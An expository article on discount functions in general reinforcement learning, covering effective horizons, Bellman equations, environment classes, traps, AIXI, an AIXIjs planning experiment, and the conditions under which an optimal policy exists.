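# Discounting in general reinforcement learning and what it assumes about the environment

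## Agents, environments and the value of a policy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn from reward. The agent acts, observes the result, receives a numerical reward, and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Most theory in the field assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, that there are only finitely many states, and that the agent can recover from any mistake. General reinforcement learning drops these assumptions. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter started the theory around 2000. It concerns how well an agent could do in an environment it hardly knows in advance, regardless of how much computation this takes.

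An agent that may run forever needs a way to weigh a reward today against a reward in the far future. The standard method is a discount function, which assigns a weight to the reward at each time step. The weights keep infinite sums of rewards finite, but they also determine how far ahead the agent looks, whether it sticks to its plans and how much time it can devote to learning. A discount function that suits one kind of environment can fail badly in another.

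### The interaction loop

Time runs in discrete steps $t = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ from a finite set. The environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1, and then step $t+1$ begins. For a robot, the actions might be motor commands, the observations camera images, and the reward a score from a human supervisor. The history before step $t$ is everything that has passed between the two:

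$$h_{<t} = a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}.$$

Two rules produce it. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$ of each next action after every history. An environment $\nu$ gives the probability $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$ of each next percept after every history and action. Multiplying the two along the way gives the probability of a whole history:

$$\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t-1} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})\, \nu(e_k \mid h_{<k} a_k).$$

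If a policy pulls the left lever with probability 0.5 and the left lever gives reward 1 with probability 0.6, the one-step history "left, reward 1" has probability 0.3. The only structural requirement on the environment $\nu$ is that a percept may depend on past and present actions but not on future ones. The general reinforcement learning problem is to find a policy that collects a lot of reward in every environment of some large class, when the agent does not know which one it is in.

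The agent conditions on the entire history, which grows without limit, because an agent that does not know its environment cannot tell which percepts are safe to forget. Suppose a screen shows a door code at step 3 and the door asks for it at step 5,000. An agent that keeps only its last hundred percepts will no longer have the code. For any fixed rule about what to forget, there is an environment in which the forgotten item decides all later reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give essentially this reason for not assuming the Markov property, which holds when the present observation and action are enough to predict what comes next. An agent meant to succeed across a vast range of environments cannot rely on that property.

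The second reason to keep the full history applies even when the environment has no memory. Earlier pulls do not affect the payouts of a slot machine with a fixed payout rate, but a player who does not know the rate has to remember how those pulls went. Two counts, pulls and wins, could replace the full record, but only because the player assumes that the rate never changes. Every shorter summary of the past rests on an assumption of this sort, and a fully general learner makes none.

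One remaining assumption is that the agent stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. This fits a chess program but fits a robot less well because, as Aslanides (2016) notes in *AIXIJS*, a real agent is embedded in the world it acts on.

### From rewards to value

Adding up all the rewards a policy will ever receive doesn't always distinguish better policies from worse ones, because the sum can be infinite. A policy that earns a reward of 1 at every step and one that earns 1 at every tenth step both have an infinite sum, so they rank as equal, even though the first has collected about ten times as much after many steps.

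Summing rewards only up to a lifespan $m$ keeps the total finite, but Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, lists two faults in this approach. The lifespan is often not known in advance, and the truncated sum gives early and late rewards equal weight, which can be catastrophic as $m$ grows. His example is an agent with two actions, $a$ and $b$, that earns nothing until it first takes $b$. If it does so at step $k$, it receives $(k-1)/k$ once and nothing afterwards. With lifespan $m$, the best plan is to wait until the last step to take $b$. As $m$ goes to infinity, this plan becomes waiting forever, which earns zero, although the agent could have earned a reward arbitrarily close to 1. With an infinite lifespan there is no best policy, even though every sum is finite, because taking $b$ one step later always earns more.

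A discount function removes both troubles. It is a sequence of weights $\gamma_t \ge 0$ with a finite sum, and its normaliser is the weight that remains from step $t$ onwards:

$$\Gamma_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k < \infty.$$

The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after history $h_{<t}$ is the expected discounted sum of future rewards, divided by the normaliser:

$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\, \mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\!\left[\, \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k r_k \;\middle|\; h_{<t} \right].$$

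If no weight remains ($\Gamma_t = 0$), the value is 0 by convention. Otherwise the fractions $\gamma_k/\Gamma_t$ add up to one, so the value is a weighted average of the remaining rewards and lies between 0 and 1 if all the rewards do.

Three discounts will serve as examples. Geometric discounting sets $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$ for a constant $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and nearly all practical reinforcement learning uses it. The quadratic discount sets $\gamma_t = 1/(t(t+1))$, which gives the normaliser $\Gamma_t = 1/t$. A finite lifespan is also a discount, with $\gamma_t = 1$ up to step $m$ and $\gamma_t = 0$ afterwards.

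In Hutter's waiting problem, the best time to take action $b$ under the geometric discount with $\gamma = 0.9$ is step 4. Under the quadratic discount it is step 2, where the agent receives a reward of 1/2 with weight 1/6. Both answers are finite and definite, but the environment does not determine which one is right.

Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ leaves the best policy after a given history unchanged, because every policy's discounted sum is divided by the same number, but it makes values at different times comparable. For example, with a reward of 1 at every step and a geometric discount with $\gamma = 0.9$, the raw discounted sum is 9 at step 1 and about 0.00027 at step 100, although the agent's prospects have not changed. The normalised value is 1 both times. This matters when asking whether a learning agent's value approaches the best possible value in the long run, since without the normaliser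 the gap between them shrinks to zero however the agent behaves. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write the geometric normaliser as a factor $1-\gamma$ in front of the sum, whereas Wyeth and Hutter leave it out.

The discount weight depends on the time step at which a reward arrives, not on the delay until then. The reward at step 50 has weight $\gamma_{50}$ whether the agent considers it from step 1 or from step 49. An agent that instead restarts its discount at every step can abandon plans it made earlier.

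### The Bellman equation for an arbitrary discount

The value after one history depends on the values after the histories that can follow it. To see how, split off the first term of the sum. The reward $r_t$ enters with weight $\gamma_t/\Gamma_t$. The rest is the discounted sum from step $t+1$, which equals $\Gamma_{t+1}$ times the value at that step, so after division by $\Gamma_t$ that value enters with weight $\Gamma_{t+1}/\Gamma_t$. Averaging over the possible actions and percepts gives

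$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) = \sum_{a_t} \pi(a_t \mid h_{<t}) \sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t) \left[ \frac{\gamma_t}{\Gamma_t}\, r_t + \frac{\Gamma_{t+1}}{\Gamma_t}\, V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t} a_t e_t) \right].$$

This is the Bellman equation in the form that holds for any discount function. Since $\Gamma_t = \gamma_t + \Gamma_{t+1}$, the two weights add up to one, so the present value is an average of this step's reward and the value that follows, weighted by the discount function.

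Geometric discounting always gives the present reward a weight of $1-\gamma$ and the future a weight of $\gamma$, which is how Kim and Lee write it. Under the quadratic discount, these weights are $1/(t+1)$ and $t/(t+1)$, so the present reward gets half the weight at step 1, one tenth at step 9 (the same share as under geometric discounting with $\gamma = 0.9$) and one hundredth at step 99. With a finite lifespan of ten steps, the present reward's share instead rises from one tenth at step 1 to one half at step 9 and to the whole weight at step 10. The effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that hold most of the remaining weight, therefore stays constant under geometric discounting, grows under quadratic discounting and shrinks with a finite lifespan.

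A small case shows the equation at work. Let the reward be 0 now and 1 at every later step, with geometric $\gamma = 0.9$. From the next step on the agent only ever receives 1, so the value there is 1. The equation gives

$$0.1 \times 0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9.$$

Under a geometric discount with factor 0.9, receiving 0 now and 1 at every later step has value 0.9, a tenth less than the attainable value of 1. Receiving 1 now and 0 ever after has value 0.1. Under the quadratic discount, the first reward sequence has value $t/(t+1)$ at step $t$, which is 0.5 at step 1 and 0.99 at step 99. Giving up reward for one step to gain it permanently therefore loses the quadratic agent half the attainable value at step 1 but only a hundredth at step 99, while the geometric agent loses a tenth at every step. Learning often requires this kind of short sacrifice for a permanent gain.

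The optimal value $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ is the highest value that any policy achieves after $h_{<t}$. A policy is optimal in $\nu$ if it attains this value after every history, including histories that its own actions would never lead to. The Bellman equation for $V^*_\nu$ is the same as the one for a policy's value, except that a maximum over actions replaces the average over the policy's actions. An optimal policy exists if the weights have a finite sum, the rewards are bounded, and the sets of actions and percepts are finite.

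### Classes of environments

An agent that knows its environment only has to plan. If it must learn about the environment, how well it can do depends on which environments are possible, and theorems in this field are nearly always stated for a specified class of environments.

| Class | Defining property | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | There are no observations, and the reward depends only on the current action | Two slot machines that pay 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.6 |
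| Markov decision process (MDP) | The latest observation and the current action fix the probabilities of the next percept | Tic-tac-toe, game after game, against an opponent with a fixed strategy |
| Partially observable MDP | A hidden state changes as in an MDP, and the agent sees only percepts that depend on it | A robot in a maze that senses nothing but the walls next to it |
| Ergodic MDP | Under every policy, the agent gets from any state to any other in finite expected time | Two rooms, where chance moves the agent between them whatever it does |
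| Weakly communicating MDP | For any two states, some policy gets from the first to the second in finite expected time | Two rooms and a door that the agent can choose to open |
| Deterministic computable | A program outputs the next percept, given the history and the action | Reward 1 whenever the action matches the next binary digit of π |
| Stochastic computable | A program computes the probability of each next percept | The same game, except that a correct digit pays only with probability 0.9 |

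Several of these classes nest. A bandit is an MDP with a single state, so it is ergodic. Every ergodic MDP is weakly communicating, because weak communication requires only some policy to do what ergodicity requires of every policy. The room with the door is weakly communicating but not ergodic, since a policy that never touches the handle never leaves. Every MDP is a partially observable MDP in which the agent observes the full state. Deterministic computable environments are stochastic computable environments in which all probabilities are 0 or 1. A partially observable MDP with finitely many states is a stochastic computable environment if a program can compute its transition probabilities. The converse is false, because the digits of π never settle into a repeating pattern and so no finite number of hidden states can reproduce the digit game.

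If infinitely many hidden states are allowed, however, the history itself can serve as the state. Aslanides uses this idea to present the general setting as a partially observable MDP, in which the state includes enough of the past to restore the Markov property. This is correct, but it does not make learning easier. A history never occurs twice, so the agent never revisits a state and cannot use the usual method of learning from repeated visits.

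Terms for classes of MDP vary between papers. Work on general reinforcement learning has used "weakly communicating" for the property defined in the table, which is called "communicating" elsewhere. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) traces "communicating" to Bather in 1973 and "weakly communicating" to Platzman in 1977. In this older usage, a weakly communicating MDP may also have states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy. *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the same two definitions.

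*Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2026) adds the class of unichain MDPs. An MDP is unichain if every deterministic policy ends up circulating in a single set of states, perhaps after passing through others. Ergodic MDPs are unichain, and unichain MDPs are weakly communicating in the older, wider sense. The paper's definition of "ergodic" also excludes chains that cycle with a fixed period. These differences are minor for most questions about discounting, because under either meaning of "weakly communicating" the best long-run average reward is the same from every starting state.

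That equality fails when an environment contains traps. A trap is a situation that the agent can enter but from which it can never regain the value it had before. The loss need not be total. Hutter's example of something irreversible is losing an arm, after which the agent may still be able to get plenty of reward, but less than before. Aslanides considers a more severe case, a state with very low reward and no way out. A weakly communicating MDP, as the table defines it, has no traps. Wherever a mistake leads, some policy leads back, so the agent loses only time.

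Traps can occur even in a deterministic environment with two fully observed states, as *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows. In the first state, action $a$ earns 1 and the agent stays where it is. Action $b$ takes it to the second state, where it earns 0 for ever. Suppose there is also a second environment in which $a$ and $b$ swap roles. The agent cannot tell which environment it is in until it has acted, and by then it may already be trapped. If the action that leads to the trap earns 0, a policy that starts with $a$ with probability $p$ has value at most $p$ in one environment and at most $1-p$ in the other. In at least one of them, it therefore gets no more than half of the maximum possible value. This bound is the same for every discount function.

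Kosoy also defines which actions avoid traps without fixing a discount. In a finite MDP, the definition uses the best value achievable after each action under geometric discounting, in the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. An action enters no trap if its limit is as high as that of any other action in the same state. Temporary setbacks do not affect the limit, so only permanent ones count as traps.

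### The Bayesian mixture and AIXI

An agent that does not know its environment can hedge across candidates. Take a countable class $\mathcal{M}$ of environments and give each member $\nu$ a positive prior weight $w(\nu)$, with the weights summing to one. The Bayesian mixture $\xi$ assigns to each sequence of percepts the weighted average of the probabilities that the candidates assign to it:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}),$$

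where the double bar marks the actions as inputs and not as events that the environment predicts. The mixture is itself an environment, so all the definitions above apply to it. As percepts arrive, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the candidates that predicted them well, and the value of a policy in $\xi$ is the average of its values in the candidates under the updated weights. A Bayes-optimal agent follows an optimal policy for $\xi$. In Kosoy's pair, with weight 0.7 on the environment where $a$ is safe, action $a$ has value 0.7 and action $b$ has value 0.3, so the agent takes $a$. If it was in the twin all along, its first percept reveals this with certainty, and the information is worth nothing to it.

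AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the Bayes-optimal agent whose mixture covers all computable environments. Its prior is $w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)}$, up to a constant factor, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $\nu$, so simple environments get exponentially more weight than complicated ones. (Kim and Lee use the name more loosely, for the Bayes-optimal agent of any countable class.) No program can compute AIXI exactly. Its class is also slightly larger than the set of computable environments, because no algorithm can determine which programs eventually stop producing percepts. Wyeth and Hutter, like most of the literature, therefore include environments that may end.

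*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the agent that maximises expected reward averaged over all computable environments under this prior, and hence as the upper bound on a measure of intelligence built from the same average. The bound holds by definition and is relative to the prior. We want to know how the agent performs in the single environment it actually inhabits, but the guarantee there is much weaker. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points to priors, each with positive weight on every computable environment, under which AIXI never comes to act optimally. The definition of AIXI also doesn't specify the discount function, so each choice of $\gamma_t$ gives a different AIXI.

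## How the discount function sets the effective horizon

The effective horizon becomes an exact number once we fix the share $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight that may lie beyond it. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as

$$H_t(\varepsilon) = \min\{\,k : \Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t \le \varepsilon\,\}.$$

The fraction is the share of the weight remaining at step $t$ that is still left after another $k$ steps. For example, $H_t(0.01)$ is the number of steps needed to cover 99% of that weight.

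Under geometric discounting $\Gamma_t = \gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$, so the fraction of the weight that lies beyond the next $k$ steps is $\gamma^k$, which doesn't depend on the agent's age $t$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, it takes 14 steps to cover half the weight ($0.95^{14} \approx 0.488$) and 90 steps to cover 99%. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it takes 459 steps to cover 99%.

Under the quadratic discount, the total weight from step $t$ onward is $\Gamma_t = 1/t$, so the fraction of it that lies beyond the next $k$ steps is $t/(t+k)$. This fraction falls to one half at $k = t$ and to one hundredth at $k = 99t$. At step 10, half the remaining weight falls in the next 10 steps and 99% in the next 990. At step 1,000, the same shares fall in the next 1,000 and 99,000 steps.

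Definitions of the horizon differ slightly. Hutter fixes $\varepsilon$ at one half, so his horizon is a single number for each age. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines the horizon by the share of weight it covers instead of the share left over, so its $H_t(0.99)$ corresponds to Leike's $H_t(0.01)$. It also counts only the steps after the present one, so for $\gamma = 0.95$ its half-weight horizon is 13, while Leike's is 14.

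### Horizons that shrink, stay fixed or grow

The table combines discounts that Hutter and Leike list. For the parameter in the first column, the last two columns show how many steps hold half the remaining weight at two ages.

| Discount | $\gamma_t$ | $\Gamma_t$ | $H_t(\varepsilon)$ | Half the weight at $t=100$ | Half the weight at $t=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime ($m = 20{,}000$) | $1$ up to step $m$, then $0$ | $m-t+1$ | $\lceil (1-\varepsilon)(m-t+1) \rceil$ | 9,951 | 5,001 |
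| Geometric ($\gamma = 0.95$) | $\gamma^t$ | $\gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$ | $\lceil \ln\varepsilon / \ln\gamma \rceil$ | 14 | 14 |
| Subgeometric | $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ | $\approx 2e^{-\sqrt t}$ | $\approx 2\sqrt t\,\ln(1/\varepsilon) + (\ln(1/\varepsilon))^2$ | ≈ 15 | ≈ 140 |
| Quadratic | $1/(t(t+1))$ | $1/t$ | $\lceil (1/\varepsilon - 1)\,t \rceil$ | 100 | 10,000 |
| Power ($\beta = 1.5$) | $t^{-\beta}$ | $\approx t^{1-\beta}/(\beta-1)$ | $\approx (\varepsilon^{-1/(\beta-1)} - 1)\,t$ | ≈ 300 | ≈ 30,000 |
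| Near-harmonic (from $t = 2$) | $1/(t \ln^2 t)$ | $\approx 1/\ln t$ | $\approx t^{1/\varepsilon} - t$ | ≈ 9,900 | ≈ 100 million |

(Leike's own entry for the subgeometric horizon lacks the factor 2 in front of $\sqrt t$, but his formula for $\Gamma_t$ implies it.)

Under subgeometric discounting, the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age, so an old agent looks ahead only a small fraction of the time it has lived. Power discounting keeps the horizon at a fixed multiple of the agent's age $t$. This multiple is very sensitive to the exponent $\beta$. Half the weight lies within about $3t$ steps for $\beta = 1.5$, within about $1{,}000t$ for $\beta = 1.1$, and within about $10^{30}t$ for $\beta = 1.01$. Under near-harmonic discounting, the ratio of horizon to age grows without limit.

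The choice of $\varepsilon$ matters much more for slowly declining discounts than for geometric ones. Raising the share of weight covered from 50% to 99% multiplies the geometric horizon by less than 7 but the quadratic horizon by 99. For the near-harmonic discount at step 100, the horizon grows from about 9,900 steps to about $10^{200}$. Saying that an agent looks a hundred steps ahead therefore means little without stating the share of weight those steps cover.

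Hutter also uses a second measure, the quasi-horizon $\Gamma_t/\gamma_t$, which is the reciprocal of the present reward's share of the remaining weight. Under geometric discounting it equals $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 20 steps for $\gamma = 0.95$, and these 20 steps hold about 64% of the weight. Under the quadratic discount it is $t+1$, almost the same as the half-weight horizon. The two measures differ widely under the near-harmonic discount, where the quasi-horizon grows like $t\ln t$ but the half-weight horizon is about $t^2$ steps.

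Lattimore and Hutter give two reasons for allowing an agent's horizon to grow. The first is that people generally become less short-sighted as they grow older, and a discount function should allow an agent to do the same. The second is that whether any agent can learn to act optimally in a large class of environments depends on how its horizon grows.

### What the agent can ignore

The effective horizon limits how much the distant future can matter to an agent. Suppose a planner ignores every reward from step $m$ onwards. To see how far this can change the value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, split the sum at $m$:

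$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\!\left[\sum_{k=t}^{m-1}\gamma_k r_k \,\middle|\, h_{<t}\right] + \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\!\left[\sum_{k=m}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\middle|\, h_{<t}\right].$$

The first term is the truncated value. Since every reward lies between 0 and 1, the sum in the second term lies between 0 and $\gamma_m + \gamma_{m+1} + \dots = \Gamma_m$. Truncation therefore lowers the value by at most $\Gamma_m/\Gamma_t$. If $m = t + H_t(\varepsilon)$, the error is at most $\varepsilon$.

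Leike's proof assumes nothing about the environment except the range of the rewards. No better bound holds in general, because in an environment that gives reward 0 before step $m$ and reward 1 from then on, truncation loses exactly $\Gamma_m/\Gamma_t$.

If two environments behave identically until step $m$, any policy has the same truncated value in both, so its full values differ by at most $\Gamma_m/\Gamma_t$, however the environments differ afterwards. The optimal values therefore also differ by at most this amount. An agent that plans for the wrong environment loses at most twice as much, since it may overestimate the value of its own plan by $\Gamma_m/\Gamma_t$ and underestimate that of the best plan by the same amount. For example, with $\gamma = 0.95$, if one of two such environments ends in 90 steps and the other then gives the maximum reward forever, their values differ by less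 than 0.01.

Learning is easier in one respect when the agent's horizon never exceeds a fixed number of steps, because the agent only needs accurate predictions that far ahead. Leike proves that if these predictions become accurate along the agent's own path, its estimate of its current policy's value does too. His corresponding theorem for unbounded horizons requires predictions of the entire infinite future to converge.

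Kim and Lee similarly rely on a bounded horizon. Their agent predicts its own discounted reward over a fixed number of steps instead of modeling its environment, and this works only if that number is large enough at every age. They therefore extend their results beyond geometric discounting only to discounts for which the ratio $\gamma_{t+1}/\gamma_t$ eventually stays below some constant less than 1. The extension does not cover the quadratic discount, because its ratio is $t/(t+2)$, which approaches 1.

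But a fixed horizon also makes an agent indifferent to things that matter for its long-run reward. Hutter points out that every horizon is too short for some task, and gives the example that a horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

In a simpler task, the agent makes a one-time choice at step $t$ between a reward of 1/2 at every step from then on and an investment that gives a reward of 0 for $n$ steps and 1 at every step after that. The first option has value 1/2 under every discount. The investment has value $\Gamma_{t+n}/\Gamma_t$, which is at most 1/2 exactly when $n$ is at least $H_t(1/2)$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the agent accepts a wait of 13 steps but rejects a wait of 14, whatever the value of $t$, even though the investment would double its reward at every step after the first 14. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 increases $H_t(1/2)$ from 14 to 69, so the agent still rejects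 investments that require a wait of 69 steps or more.

A quadratic agent accepts a wait of $n$ steps if it is more than $n$ steps old. For example, it turns down a 1,000-step investment at step 500 but accepts the same offer at step 1,001. At every age it finds some investments too slow, but it will accept any fixed waiting time once it is old enough. The drawback is that its planning problem grows with age, because the truncation bound provides no fixed lookahead that is sufficient at every age.

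### How long is a step?

All these horizons are numbers of steps, and the theory does not specify how long a step lasts. This matters little for representing the environment, since, as Lattimore and Hutter (2011) note in *Time Consistent Discounting*, a discrete environment can approximate any continuous one arbitrarily well. Leike adds that a robot's electronics work at discrete frequencies anyway. But we can't tell from either point which discount to use when the step length changes.

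A robot that makes one decision a second with $\gamma = 0.99$ has a 99% horizon of 459 steps, or 7 minutes and 39 seconds. If an engineer speeds up the controller to ten decisions a second and leaves $\gamma$ alone, the same 459 steps pass in about 46 seconds. The discount per second falls from 0.99 to $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.904. The engineer has unintentionally made rewards five minutes away count for much less, although the task is the same. To keep the old horizon in seconds, the engineer would have to raise $\gamma$ to $0.99^{1/10}$, about 0.999.

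Using a per-step $\gamma$ thus assumes something about the pace of the interaction, and also that all steps are equally long. If one action takes a second and another takes a minute, both discount later rewards by a single factor of $\gamma$, so the agent has less reason to prefer the faster action than it would if it discounted by elapsed time.

Under power discounting, by contrast, shortening the steps tenfold leaves the agent's horizon in seconds unchanged, because the agent is ten times older in steps and its horizon in steps grows by the same factor. An agent with quadratic discounting that has run for an hour puts half its weight on the next hour, whatever the step length. Hutter considers it an advantage of power discounting that the designer need not fix a time scale in advance. The designer still has to decide when step 1 was, though. If the robot restarts and resets its step counter,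 it becomes short-sighted again, whereas a geometric agent's horizon would stay the same.

The subgeometric and near-harmonic discounts lack this invariance. If steps are ten times shorter, the half-weight horizon in seconds shrinks to roughly a third of its length under the subgeometric discount at large ages and grows about tenfold under the near-harmonic one.

### An experiment with three discounts

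*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tests how different discount functions affect an agent's behaviour. The experiments use AIXIjs, a simulation platform that Aslanides built for general reinforcement learning. The agent, AIμ, knows the true environment from the start and only has to plan, so learning cannot cause any change in its behaviour.

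The environment is a small deterministic MDP with two actions. One gives an immediate reward of 4 and returns the agent to the start. The other gives nothing for five steps and 1,000 on the sixth, provided that the agent doesn't switch in between. The long route averages about 167 per step, against 4 for the short one. Over 200 steps, the long route yielded 33,000 and the short one 792.

The agent could not compute the value of every plan exactly, so it used Monte-Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the actions that have looked best so far. An exploration constant determines how often the search also tries other actions. The agent looked ahead 10 steps with 10,000 simulations for geometric and hyperbolic discounting, and 7 steps with 100,000 simulations for power discounting.

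Under geometric discounting, the agent took the short route for every tested $\gamma$ up to 0.4 and the long one from 0.6 upwards. At 0.5 it switched between the two, which Lamont and colleagues attributed to search errors when the options are close in value. These thresholds are low because the rewards are so unequal. With the largest reward rescaled to 1, the short route gives only 0.004 per step, so even a hundredth of the discount weight can determine which route the agent takes, and an $\varepsilon$ of one half would be far too coarse.

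Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward $d$ steps away the weight $1/(1+\kappa d)$, with $d$ always counted from the agent's current step. In the conference version of their paper, Lamont and colleagues report that the agent took the long route for $\kappa$ below 1.8 and the short one from 1.8 upwards. (The longer version reverses these inequalities, which cannot be right, since a larger $\kappa$ means steeper discounting.) At exactly 1.8, the agent planned at every step to start the long route one step later and never did. The weights have an infinite sum, so they have no effective horizon, and the values were finite only because the planner looked just 10 steps ahead.

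The agent with power discounting ($\beta = 1.01$) changed its behaviour as it aged. It took the short route for about the first 100 steps, then began to collect the large reward. At first it went back to the small reward for a few steps in between, but by the end it followed the long route without interruption. Its total of 15,412 corresponds to 15 large rewards and 103 small ones. Lamont and colleagues date the change to around step 100 on their poster and say that the growing effective horizon directly caused it.

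This explanation doesn't fit the numbers. At step 1 the large reward takes six steps to reach and has weight $6^{-1.01}$, so it is worth about 164, while six small rewards together are worth about 10. An exact planner with the same discount and the same seven-step look-ahead would have started the long route immediately. The effective horizon was also already long at the start, since with $\beta = 1.01$ half the weight at step 1 lies more than $10^{29}$ steps away. The seven steps the planner considered held less than 3% of the weight. The hyperbolic agent's delay at $\kappa = 1.8$ raises the same doubt, because starting the long route at once was worth about 100 and starting it one step later about 89.

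The planner is the more likely cause. The search has to find one particular sequence of six actions, and an exploration constant as low as the one used for power discounting makes it settle quickly on whatever gives reward first. The values in this experiment also lack the normaliser $1/\Gamma_t$, so under power discounting they shrink as the agent ages, while the search's bonus for trying other actions does not. An older agent therefore explores more widely in its simulations and is more likely to find the large reward. Testing whether this explains a change as late as step 100 would require rerunning the experiment with normalised values. Aslanides had already seen a similar planning failure in a small grid world, where AIμ never found the source of reward when the search drew too few simulations, even though the agent knew exactly where it was.

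Lamont and colleagues say that their results depend on suitable settings for the search. The experiment shows that an agent with power discounting can turn from short-sighted to far-sighted behaviour without changing its discount function, but it does not show that the discount function caused the change. Setting the large reward to 30 instead of 1,000 would give a cleaner test. Under the same power discount, six small rewards would then be worth more than the large one up to step 8 and less from step 9 onwards, so an exact planner's preference between the two would depend on its age.

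## What must hold for the value to be finite and an optimal policy to exist

An agent that takes its whole future into account, unlike the planner in the experiment with three discounts, needs conditions that keep the value finite. A finite value does not guarantee that an optimal policy exists. Leike uses a standard set of four conditions: the discount weights have a finite sum, rewards lie between 0 and 1, the sets of actions and percepts are finite, and the discount function is computable.

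### Summable weights and bounded rewards

If the weights are summable (their sum is finite) and no reward exceeds 1, then the discounted sum of rewards from step $t$ onwards is at most $\Gamma_t$ in every environment. If either condition fails, the sum can be infinite. A constant positive reward without a discount has an infinite sum. So does a reward of $2^t$ at step $t$ with $\gamma = 0.9$, because the weighted reward is $0.9^t \times 2^t = 1.8^t$, which grows without limit.

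Under a particular discount, the discounted sum can be finite even if the rewards grow without bound. If the reward at step $t$ is $t$, the sum under $\gamma = 0.9$ is 90. Under the quadratic discount, the weighted rewards are $1/(t+1)$, and their sum is infinite. Only bounded rewards guarantee a finite sum under every summable discount. In any unbounded sequence of rewards, we can choose a step where the reward exceeds 2, a later one where it exceeds 4, then 8, and so on. If these steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and all other steps have weight 0, the weights sum to 1. Each chosen step then adds more than 1 to the discounted sum, so the sum is infinite.

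Bounded rewards can always be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Replacing every reward $r$ by $cr + d$, with $c$ positive, turns each normalised value $V$ into $cV + d$, so the ranking of policies does not change. For example, a designer whose rewards run from −50 to 150 can use $(r + 50)/200$ instead. In an environment that may stop, however, adding a constant can change the ranking.

No such rescaling brings unbounded rewards into the range from 0 to 1. A curved function such as $r/(1+r)$ does, but it can change which choice is best. Suppose the agent can have a reward of 1 for certain, or toss a fair coin for a reward of 0 or 3. The toss is better because its expected reward is 1.5. After the transformation, the certain reward is worth 1/2 and the toss 3/8, so the agent should refuse the toss. Requiring bounded rewards therefore excludes some environments, but no others are lost by also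 requiring rewards to lie between 0 and 1.

### Finite sets of actions and percepts

With infinitely many actions, there may be no best one even if the value is finite. If action $n$ pays $1 - 1/n$, the agent can get as close to 1 as it likes, but action $n + 1$ always pays more than action $n$. Lattimore and Hutter note that without finite sets one would have to settle for $\varepsilon$-optimal policies, which come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value. In this example, any action numbered above 100 is good enough for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. They expect some of their results to still hold with an extra error of $\varepsilon$.

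Such a policy must come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum after every history. Leike points out that near-optimality at the start does not guarantee near-optimality later. Under $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that acts optimally for 50 steps and then earns nothing loses at most $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005, of its value at step 1, but it may lose all of its value at step 51.

Leike suggests that compact sets might replace finite ones. A set of numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded, like the steering angles from −30 to 30 degrees with both ends included. The reward would also have to vary continuously with the action. If each action $a$ from 0 to 1 gives reward $a$, except that $a = 1$ gives reward 0, there is again no best action.

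Requiring a finite set of percepts guarantees that rewards are bounded, because each percept includes a reward and so there is a largest reward. With infinitely many percepts, the expected reward can be infinite at a single step. Suppose a lever gives a reward of $2^n$ with probability $2^{-n}$ for $n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$. Each possible reward adds 1 to the expectation, which is therefore infinite. A second lever that always gives 1 more than the first also has an infinite expected reward, so the value function assigns both levers the same value.

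If rewards are bounded and there are finitely many actions, an optimal policy exists even with infinitely many percepts, because after every history the agent can compare the actions and choose one with the highest optimal value. In practice, finite action and percept sets are a mild restriction. As Leike notes, they mean only that the agent takes in and sends out a finite amount of information at each step. Any digital camera, for example, supplies a finite amount of information per image.

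### Why some policy is best

Lattimore and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists in every environment if the weights are summable, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the sets of actions and observations are finite. They allow infinitely many possible rewards but assume that the history and the action determine the reward. The theorem doesn't require the environment to be Markov, fully observed or free of traps.

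The proof defines the distance between two policies as $e^{-T}$, where $T$ is the first step at which they would act differently after some history, so policies that agree for a long time are close. It then shows that an infinite sequence of ever better policies has a limit, and that the value of this limit policy is the limit of their values.

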